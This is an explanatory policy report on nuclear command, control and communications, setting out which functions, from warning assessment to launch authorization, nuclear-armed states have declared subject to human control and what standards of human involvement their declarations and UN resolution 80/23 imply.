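# Which nuclear command functions a state should declare human-only

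## How a nuclear launch decision is made, and what a declaration can cover

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to watch for attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and direct its nuclear forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the nuclear-weapon states of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty; India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not parties to it. Most of the nine have made a human-control declaration, a public statement that humans will keep control of some or all nuclear command functions. None has published a list of those functions. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025)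 found broad agreement on the principle of human control but little clarity about which actions it applies to.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) describes the decision to use nuclear weapons as the intended end of a long process that involves many interdependent systems. Machines already do a good share of the work in that process, so what a declaration covers depends on where along it the state draws the line between human and machine functions.

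### From the sensor to the launch

The fullest public account of this process covers the United States, where it begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars that track the missile in flight. Software automatically raises an alert when the signals exceed preset thresholds. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, the US system does this only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the rule's official name, "dual phenomenology". The two sources must work on different physical principles, as infrared and radar do, so that whatever deceives one is less likely to deceive the other.

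Warning assessment means judging whether a sensor alarm reflects a real attack, and under US procedure people make this judgement. According to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, staff confirm automated displays of the event in voice conferences with the sensor sites. The commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US–Canadian warning command, judges whether the information is valid. For areas outside North America, the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, validates the warning.

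Attack characterization is the judgement of who is attacking, with what, on what scale and against which targets. Computers do more of the work at this stage. Saltini and colleagues explain that once sensors report a launch, decision-support systems calculate each incoming weapon's trajectory, predicted point of impact and time to target, and check the tracks against intelligence databases. Decision support is software that sorts information, drafts options or recommends a course of action to a human who decides. US documents treat warning assessment and attack characterization as a single process, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, but either can fail without the other. For example, an alarm may be real while the count of missiles is wrong.

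Officers pass the assessment to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference. The president then hears each option's likely results and its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. Those options rest largely on planning done long before. STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets, intelligence analysts estimate how well each would withstand a nuclear explosion, and planners match weapons to aim points. This is target selection, the choice of what a nuclear weapon would strike, in a peacetime plan or in a crisis. Retargeting means changing a weapon's assigned target after the plan is approved.

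Launch authorization is the decision to use nuclear weapons, made by the person with the authority to do so. In the United States that person is the president, and the most senior officials only advise. Execution means sending, authenticating and carrying out the order. Software can compose the authenticated message within moments of the president's decision. Cables, satellites and relay aircraft carry it to missile crews and bombers, and very-low-frequency transmitters reach submerged submarines. The crew of one relay aircraft, the E-6B, can also launch land-based missiles from the air as a backup to the control centers on the ground. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), said that the submarines would fire in 15 minutes and that nobody could reverse the order.

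Alongside these steps, a government may order force dispersal, which means moving bombers, submarines or mobile launchers out of their bases so that they survive an attack. It may do this days before any alarm, because a crisis is getting worse, or within minutes of one. Dispersal does not launch any weapons, and it can ease the time pressure on the other steps, since leaders whose forces can survive a first strike have less reason to launch in a hurry.

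### How much time each step has

Long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines close to the US coast might take half that. If a president wants to fire before the attack damages US weapons or the command system, identifying and assessing the attack, communicating, deciding and launching must all happen within that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The president would presumably have less time in a close-range submarine attack than in a long-range attack from Russian territory.

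On these figures, the steps around the president's decision take up most of the half hour. That explains much of the military interest in automating them, because a minute saved in assessment could give a leader another minute to think. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop of 30 officials and specialists, records a concern that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions and leave leaders with less time than before.

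Launch under attack, the official US term, means launching after warning of incoming missiles but before they land. Many writers call this launch on warning, and Su and colleagues consider the US term misleading because no enemy warhead has exploded yet. The option dates from the Cold War, when US doctrine held that deterrence required the ability to retaliate even if the Soviet Union attacked. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics outside the government say the time pressure could itself cause an accidental launch. The United States is probably not alone in wanting the option. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed, and US officials see China's new missile silos as evidence of a shift in that direction.

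A leader does not have to act at this speed. IDA, a research institute that advises the US Defense Department, points out that a president can always hold fire and keep gathering information, though waiting may sometimes leave the country in a worse position. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises. The burden of a human-only rule therefore varies greatly between functions. Planners who choose targets in peacetime have time for a second and third human check, while officers who assess a warning have a few minutes at most.

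### The six functions and US doctrine

US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, and Shanahan gives their official definitions. Force management means assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Planning means developing and modifying plans for using them. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and distributing information on forces, possible targets and events around the world. Decision-making means assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use. Force direction means carrying out whatever the president decides, including a decision to stop. The six functions that a state might declare human-only fit into this scheme as follows.

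| Candidate function | Place in US doctrine | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Launch authorization | Decision-making | Execution of the order belongs to force direction |
| Warning assessment | Situation monitoring | The same category includes routine watch on world events |
| Attack characterization | Situation monitoring | The result also shapes the options that leaders consider |
| Target selection | Planning | A choice between options during a crisis is part of decision-making |
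| Retargeting | Planning | Sending a new target to the weapon is closer to force direction |
| Force dispersal | Force management | The same category includes maintenance and supply |

The Federation of American Scientists explicitly puts attack assessment under situation monitoring and orders to disperse under force management. The other placements follow from the definitions.

The five US categories are too broad for a pledge. If a state promised to keep all of force management human-only, a person would have to approve every order for spare parts, even though the workshop saw little risk and some gain in safety from using artificial intelligence (AI) in that area. Each of the six narrower functions involves a single judgement or act, and a state can say which official is responsible for it.

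Naming judgements rather than systems also helps because it is hard to say where NC3 ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in US NC3. Saltini and colleagues quote an older government account that most of these also serve conventional forces. Shanahan worries most about systems outside NC3 that are never labelled nuclear, such as intelligence databases, image-recognition programs and office software, because leaders may not know that AI has influenced the information they see. A declaration about "NC3 systems" would not cover these. If a state instead declares that only humans will judge whether an attack is real, the rule applies wherever the data came from, although it does not improve the data.

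### What other states disclose

Much less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states. Su and colleagues describe NC3 structures as opaque and as varying significantly between states. They also note that in China the term NC3 refers primarily to software and applications for the technical side of command and control, while the US definition also includes the sensors, facilities and links behind all five functions. The two governments could therefore sign a joint text on human control of NC3 and mean different things by it.

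Most of what is known is about who decides and how large the network is. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia and the United States each run a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker, while China has a simpler system with less old equipment to replace. In India, only the Political Council, which is under the prime minister, can authorize nuclear use, and an Executive Council advises it. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under the prime minister, and a military staff, the Strategic Plans Division, manages nuclear matters day to day. "The person entitled to decide" may therefore be a committee. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists the receipt of data on ballistic missile launches as a condition that bears on nuclear use, so warning assessment is part of the declared path to a launch. The doctrine does not specify how Russian officers weigh such data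 or how much of the weighing software does for them.

### Old automation and new

Parts of this chain were automated decades before the current interest in AI. The Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported a US missile attack in 1983, for example, was partly automated. These older programs are rule-based. People write instructions such as "if the heat signature exceeds this value, raise an alert", and an engineer can trace any output back to the instruction that produced it.

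Machine learning systems instead find patterns in large amounts of training data, such as thousands of satellite images that do or do not contain a missile launcher, and apply them to new cases. Nobody writes the rules these systems end up following, and even specialists often cannot fully explain a given output. Performance can drop when conditions differ from those in the training data, which is a problem for nuclear warning because there have been very few real nuclear crises to learn from. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a form of machine learning that generates text. A military could use one to summarize intelligence reports for a commander or to recommend a response, but these models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false.

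Published accounts of current AI use in nuclear command appear to contradict each other. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported that AI was already part of US nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of the disagreement is probably due to different definitions of AI. The federation's summary counts rule-based programs as "classic AI" and says that the United States uses them to merge data for early warning. A background paper in the same document uses "AI", in the context of NC3, only for systems that learn from data. But that paper also says that the US military has for years used "narrow AI tools" for signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside the NC3 process, which is harder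 to reconcile with Shanahan's statement.

According to Saltini and colleagues, software in US nuclear command already characterizes threats from sensor data, tracks the readiness of forces, displays options with their consequences, and composes launch messages once a human has decided. Their primer also calls it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is being integrated, but the evidence it offers is thin. It cites statements by General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, that AI would be central to modernizing NC3. It also cites agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, but laboratory research is weak evidence that AI is being integrated into command systems.

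Accounts from 2026 differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command and warning systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work on NC3 cybersecurity was continuing. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, which draws on contracting records and commanders' statements, argues that AI is increasingly entering the systems that predict a launch before it happens. Some of those systems may lie outside NC3. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and treats better processing and presentation of warnings as something AI could bring. Rule-based automation in US warning is therefore well documented. Some machine learning is probably used there too, but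 no details are public. No public source establishes that a language model is part of any state's launch chain.

### Why states declare, and what they have to choose

A declaration can calm a rival. Participants in the workshop feared that states would assume the worst about each other, even that an adversary had wired its missiles to its early-warning system. Shanahan argues that the perception of reduced human oversight could by itself be destabilizing. A government with no such plans benefits from saying so if its rival believes it.

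A declaration can also bind the state that makes it. The Federation of American Scientists found no US government guidance on where AI may enter NC3, and expected it to enter by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. The United States is now replacing much of its old network, and a published limit would give engineers and contractors a requirement to work to before the design is settled. A third motive is to set a norm. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress and the president, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize nuclear use and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. These purposes favour different texts, because a short promise is easy for other governments to copy but engineers need to know which functions it covers.

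The drafters have to decide which functions the declaration covers. A launch-only pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but none of the steps before it. With a functional list, the state promises to keep several named command functions human-only, such as warning assessment and retargeting.

A state also has to decide what its declaration requires of the human. In a human-only function, machines may supply data but may not make the binding judgement or take the binding act. Decision support falls between data and judgement. A program that ranks three options and marks one as best does not make the binding judgement, but a tired officer may simply accept its ranking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

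Military writers usually describe a human's role as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for that person to act. For example, a missile warning goes up to the president only after an officer has confirmed it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless somebody stops it, so the same warning would go up automatically unless the officer cancelled it within, say, thirty seconds. With humans out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody has a chance to intervene. Su and colleagues point out that each country has its own understanding of human control and may equate it with being in the loop, on the loop or something else. A government that promises only "human control" has therefore not specified whether the warning would go up if the officer did nothing.

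## What nuclear-armed states have declared so far

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have stated publicly that humans will or should control nuclear weapons, or at least the decision to use them. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group (last reviewed July 2026), collects most of these statements and finds a "broad but loose consensus" among them. It also reports that governments have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

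Most of these declarations are a single sentence in a longer document, so the functions a state has promised to keep under human control depend on a few words. Some declarations cover only launch authorization. Others also cover the warning and assessment before it, or the execution of the order afterwards. A few refer to nuclear weapons in general without specifying functions.

### The French, British and US formula

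In August 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They did so in a joint working paper submitted to the Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where the treaty's parties periodically assess how it is working. Several later documents repeat this wording almost exactly.

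The word "informing" extends the promise to steps before the decision. A leader deciding whether to retaliate needs to know whether the attack is real and how large it is, so warning assessment and attack characterization are the clearest examples of informing a decision. Target selection probably counts too when planners draft the options the leader will choose from, though a government could argue that peacetime planning is too remote from any actual decision to count.

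"Executing" covers the steps after the decision, including retargeting if the leader's order requires crews to give a missile a new target. Retargeting after a routine revision of the war plan seems to fall outside the formula, because nobody has yet decided to use a weapon. Force dispersal also falls outside it, because sending bombers away from their bases to survive an attack neither informs nor carries out a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons.

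The scope of this commitment depends on the word "critical", which the three governments have not defined. Suppose software merges radar and satellite tracks before an officer sees them. If the merging is critical to informing the president, a human has to control it. If it only prepares data, the commitment covers the officer's judgement of the result but not the software. "Control and involvement" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who is only on the loop, monitoring the system and able to intervene.

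The formula covers the actions that inform and execute a decision, but it does not state that a human makes the decision. The drafters presumably took this for granted, since it would make little sense to put humans in charge of the steps before and after the decision and let a program make it. A government that wanted to remove all doubt would still have to say so explicitly.

### How the wording changed between 2022 and 2026

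The Biden administration's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". Because the promise covers decisions to terminate, a program could not end a nuclear exchange on its own, even if stopping seemed safer.

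"In the loop" is also more demanding than "involvement", because it means nothing happens until a human acts. But the term comes from rules for weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Department of Defense applied it in 2012 to systems in which a human operator must select and authorize specific targets. An officer judging whether an alarm is real does not select or authorize targets, so the definition doesn't directly cover warning assessment.

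In February 2023, the State Department tried to interest other governments in the 2022 formula by publishing a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. One of its roughly dozen recommended practices was that governments should maintain human control and involvement in the same "critical" actions. This provision allows AI to assist with those actions as long as humans control them, so DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* overstates it by describing it as a call to keep AI from any involvement in nuclear weapons employment. The version of the declaration that the State Department opened for endorsement in November 2023 contains no nuclear clause.

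The formula appeared again in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome document of a summit on responsible military AI in South Korea. Governments that endorsed it agreed that human control and involvement in these actions is "especially crucial", but did not commit to any particular practice. The Arms Control Association's factsheet lists four nuclear-armed states as endorsers: the original three (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) and Pakistan.

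The Trump administration kept the policy but changed its wording. In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, issued in May, it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy. However, the new wording omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which can make the promise wider or narrower.

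The 2022 text required a human in the loop for each critical action. The 2026 text can be read more widely, as covering every action that informs the president, whether or not anyone considers it critical. It can also be read more narrowly, as requiring only one human somewhere in the informing stage. On that reading, it might be satisfied if a general briefed the president on an assessment that software had produced from start to finish. The phrase "in all cases" rules out an exception for a surprise attack with only minutes to respond, but it does not settle which reading is right.

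In its 2026 national report, France referred back to the 2022 commitment in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

### What Congress wrote into law

Congress used different wording in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual US defense law. It declared it US policy that AI efforts "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ..." on using nuclear weapons.

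This clause on human action covers only execution. After the president decides, people must act for the order to take effect. The clause does not cover the work that informs the president, so it does not support keeping an officer in charge of warning assessment. That part of the US promise rests on executive policy, which a president can revise without Congress.

The statute is, however, more exact about the human's role than the phrase "control and involvement". A "positive" action is something a person does, such as turning a key or sending a message, so a launch system with an officer only on the loop would not meet that standard. "Should not" is still weaker than a prohibition. The most durable US text is therefore firm about execution but does not extend its human-action principle to early warning, where public accounts place most of the existing automation.

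### Declarations about the decision alone

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The pledge covers only that decision, not warning assessment, attack characterization or targeting. It does not expressly cover execution either, although human control over the decision would mean little if a machine could send a launch order without a human decision.

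The joint statement was narrower than a promise the United States had already made in 2022, but it was new for China. It remains the only statement in the Arms Control Association's list in which China specifically links human control to nuclear use. Both governments could agree to it without discussing how their early-warning systems work.

India has worded its position on human control of nuclear weapons in two ways in 2026. In February its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Taken literally, this covers not only launch but also choosing a target, changing it and sending mobile launchers out of their garrisons. It is doubtful that India meant to include these other decisions, because its next statement was narrower. On 19 October Manish Tewari,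 a member of parliament speaking for India at the UN General Assembly, said that India supports the principle "that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times (2026) reported.

Tewari's version is more demanding in one respect. A leader who approved in advance the conditions under which a machine would launch could claim to have kept control over the decision, but would find it harder to claim that a human made the decision at the time of launch. But Misri said that human control "will" remain, while Tewari described what "should" happen.

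In a submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It said it supported this principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. That wording, too, is limited to decisions on use. Pakistan also endorsed the broader Seoul document, which covers the information on which such a decision is based.

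### Declarations about nuclear weapons in general

The United Kingdom promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, two months before the joint working paper, to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems. "At all times" suggests more than the moment of launch, but "political" suggests control by ministers, who do not assess radar tracks or match weapons to aim points. The promise most naturally covers launch authorization and perhaps a major change in force posture. It also openly allows for AI in the systems around the weapons.

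Russia's wording is the broadest in subject and among the least specific. In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, Russia said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. The "field of nuclear weapons" could include all six functions, but humans could play a "decisive role" in the field as a whole while machines make some of the judgements within it. The English text is an unofficial machine translation, so its individual words are weak evidence of Russia's exact meaning.

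An earlier Russian document suggests that the vagueness is deliberate. In a comment to the UN on military AI in general, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI an important constraint and described the human decision-maker as responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" or "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Russia has thus rejected Pakistan's preferred phrase. The objection also complicates drafting a functional list, which has to describe the form of human involvement in each function, though a drafter could try to meet it by defining the terms in the text.

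China's latest full statement of arms control policy, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), calls for human control in a passage on military uses of AI in general, without applying it specifically to nuclear command. It says that people must bear the final responsibility and that human control must extend to "all relevant weapons systems", so that none of them acts without authorization. This may well include nuclear weapons, but "relevant" does not make that clear. Human control of a weapon also does not imply human control of the sensors and software that warn of an attack.

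In a separate passage of the white paper, the Chinese government describes nuclear command as highly centralized and says that units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, with strict accuracy. This implies that people at the top authorize a launch. The passage contains nothing about who or what assesses a warning, although it lists strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities that China is improving.

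China also argues in the white paper that transparency about intentions and policies has the most practical value at present, and it cites its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. That view fits a general pledge on human control better than a list of human-only functions, because a list would reveal something about how the command system works.

Neither Israel nor North Korea appears in the Arms Control Association's collection. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so a promise about how it controls them would amount to an admission. Both states voted against the General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. Their votes are weak evidence about their practice, since three states that have made detailed pledges also voted against it.

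### Trump and Xi in November 2026

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

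This is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. A nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. It is less clear whether warning assessment and attack characterization are covered, since they are judgements about what the other side is doing. They could come under "any military decisions", but Bessent's examples are operations that a state launches.

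Bessent described a weaker role for humans than Biden and Xi did in 2024, when they referred to human control over a decision. He spoke of decisions that AI makes with humans "involved", which could describe an officer who supervises a machine and steps in only when something looks wrong. He was speaking in a television interview, so it would be a mistake to read his phrasing as treaty language.

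The Chinese account describes a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described an agreement. Rediff (2026) reports that, according to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate against security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The proposal concerns AI in general and mentions no military decisions. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons or the 2024 statement. Until the two governments publish a common text, the Biden–Xi sentence remains the clearer guide to what both have accepted on nuclear use.

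### General Assembly resolution 80/23

States without nuclear weapons have asked for more than any of these declarations offers. They did so in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually cited as resolution 80/23. Mexico led the drafting, and the Assembly's record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other main sponsors. Mexico told delegates that the text created no new mechanism or process and had no budgetary cost, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the Assembly's disarmament committee.

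In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that integrate AI. All six functions depend on such systems, so the demand applies to each of them in some way. But controlling a system is different from making the judgement that the system supports. An officer who can switch off a warning computer has a form of control over it, even if the computer determines which alarms are real. The word "oversight" makes it even easier to argue that supervision is enough.

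The second paragraph addresses nuclear-weapon states that have not yet published a policy. The Assembly urges them to adopt national policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" two commitments. The first is that command systems that integrate AI will remain under human control and oversight. The second, which comes close to a launch-only pledge, is that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Operationalizing these commitments goes further than a pledge, because a government would have to explain how it applies them in practice, which it could do with a functional list. The Assembly also invites these states to inform relevant forums about their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

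If "nuclear-weapon states" has its NPT meaning here, the second paragraph does not apply to India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. The demand in the first paragraph has no such limit.

The disarmament committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows that the Central African Republic cast the ninth vote against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The resolution is not legally binding.

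France, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the opponents, objected in their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They then repeated their 2022 formula and called it a long-standing commitment. Their complaint has some basis, because the preamble mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and none for early warning or the quality of a leader's information. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also thought the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript.

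The three governments did not object to human control itself. Their own formula is in some ways stricter than the resolution, since it requires human control over particular actions. The resolution is wider because it applies to every command system. That difference may have influenced their vote, but they did not say so.

A January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarizes the other explanations. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. China abstained, but its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan argued that the text left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose about them. RSIS infers that the nuclear-weapon states did not want even a non-binding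 text to create expectations about their conduct.

This inference is plausible, at least for the United States. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation, responding to a separate resolution about military AI in general, warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralized control. The delegation did not give that reason for its vote on the nuclear text.

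The five NPT nuclear-weapon states already meet in the P5 process, the route Russia prefers. According to China's white paper, the group has produced two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, and a shared definition of human control would fit that kind of work. As of July 2026, however, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on applying the principle.

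Some of the resolution's supporters were also dissatisfied. Egypt regretted that the drafters had given up much of the text's original ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear-armed states, which still refused to support it. Switzerland pointed out that the resolution did not address the specific problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Switzerland's criticism also applies to most of the national declarations.

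The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended in May without consensus, and the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that it failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. Resolution 80/23 placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's 2026 session, where India addressed it in October. On 27 October, the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a Japanese-led nuclear disarmament resolution by 150 votes to 7, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), but it is unclear whether the committee also voted on a successor to resolution 80/23.

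### The texts side by side

None of these texts lists the six functions, so the middle column of the table shows which ones their wording covers on an ordinary reading.

| Text | Functions covered | Human role required |
|---|---|---|
| UK Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | None named; most naturally launch authorization | "Human political control" at all times |
| French, British and US working paper, August 2022; repeated October 2025 | Warning assessment, attack characterization and execution; arguably target selection | "Control and involvement" in critical actions |
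| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Same as the working paper, plus decisions to stop | In the loop for each critical action |
| US political declaration, February 2023 | Same as the working paper; no nuclear clause in the November 2023 version | "Control and involvement", as a recommended practice |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Same as the working paper | "Control and involvement", described as "especially crucial" |
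| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Launch authorization | "Human control" |
| Section 1638, US defense act for fiscal year 2025 (clause on human action) | Execution | "Positive human actions" |
| Pakistan's submission to the UN on military AI | Launch authorization | "Meaningful human control" |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | No nuclear function named; "all relevant weapons systems" | Human control and ultimate responsibility |
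| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All six, through the systems that support them | "Control and oversight"; no autonomous decision on use |
| India, February 2026 | Launch authorization; read literally, also targeting and force dispersal | "Human control" |
| US national report, May 2026 | Same stages as the Nuclear Posture Review, without the word "critical" | In the loop "in all cases" |
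| Russian national report, 2026 | None named; "the field of nuclear weapons" | "Decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |
| French national report, 2026 | Same as the working paper | Same as the working paper |
| India, October 2026 | Launch authorization | Humans take the decision |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Launch authorization by implication; nuclear weapons not mentioned | Humans "involved"; no autonomy for major military actions |

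## What "human-only" requires of the human

Most declarations so far promise human control, judgement or involvement without describing what the person has to do. Those words fit at least three arrangements, in which a person performs a function, authorizes what a machine proposes, or supervises a machine that acts by itself. These can look the same from outside the command center, but they give the human very different amounts of influence.

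### Performed, authorized or supervised

A person performs a function when they examine the evidence and make the judgement, or take the action, before any machine proposes an answer. Machines may still collect and display the data. A person authorizes a function when a machine proposes the judgement or action and nothing happens until the person accepts it. A person supervises a function when the machine's judgement or action takes effect unless the person stops it.

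Authorizing corresponds to being in the loop, and supervising to being on the loop. The usual vocabulary has no separate word for performing, since an officer who works out an answer and one who approves a machine's answer are both in the loop. The word "authorize" can also be confusing because launch authorization is itself a function. A president performs that function by weighing the evidence and the options, but only authorizes it, in the sense used here, by approving a program's single recommendation.

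Suppose an officer has two minutes to confirm a program's verdict that missiles are on the way. If the officer has to perform the assessment, they spend the two minutes examining the satellite and radar data, and the verdict stays hidden until they record an answer. If the officer only has to authorize the verdict, they see it and accept or reject it. Accepting it after five seconds, without opening the data, would satisfy the rule. If the officer supervises, the warning goes to senior commanders when the two minutes run out, even if nobody has looked at it.

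| Standard | If the program reports an attack and the officer does nothing | If the program misses a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Performed | No warning goes up | The officer may still find it in the data |
| Authorized | No warning goes up | The program asks the officer nothing, so the attack may go unnoticed |
| Supervised | The warning goes up | There is nothing for the officer to stop, so the attack may go unnoticed |

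An officer who does nothing may be ill or distracted, but may also still be unsure about the warning after two minutes. If the warning is then blocked by default, commanders may not hear of a real attack in time, but if it is passed on by default, a false alarm can reach them because the officer was too unsure to cancel it.

Performance clearly meets the definition of a human-only function. Authorization formally meets it, because the officer's acceptance is the binding act, but an officer who accepts everything adds nothing to the machine's judgement. Supervision does not meet it, because the machine makes the binding judgement whenever the officer stays silent.

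The same equipment can fall under different standards depending on how it is used, so a declaration has to cover every mode in which a system can run. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into a target. It may need human approval on one mission and attack by itself on another. A warning system could likewise require an officer's confirmation in peacetime but only an officer's supervision when the alert level rises, which is when the officer's judgement matters most.

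### When the human's role is more than formal

Authorization gives an officer real control only if the officer has enough time, information that does not come from the program, the competence to use that information, the authority to refuse, and an assurance that refusing will not bring punishment.

Time is the hardest of these to provide in nuclear warning. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that people need time to check what software tells them, which may use up the extra thinking time that planners hope faster software will provide. An officer cannot tell from a program's good average record whether it is right on this occasion. Systems that learn from data can also make mistakes of perception that no person would make, and they are opaque, which slows any check. If a program saves three minutes of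 processing but its output takes four minutes to check, the leader has one minute less to think. The argument rests on reasoning rather than measured checking times, so it casts doubt on the gain but does not rule it out.

Reports from the war in Gaza describe what a shortened check might look like. Amoroso and colleagues cite the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose unnamed source described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target by an Israeli program called Lavender, just to confirm that the person was male. But in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) consider the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" and attribute the program's use to the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, the reviewer's superiors had largely determined how much the reviewer's approval was worth.

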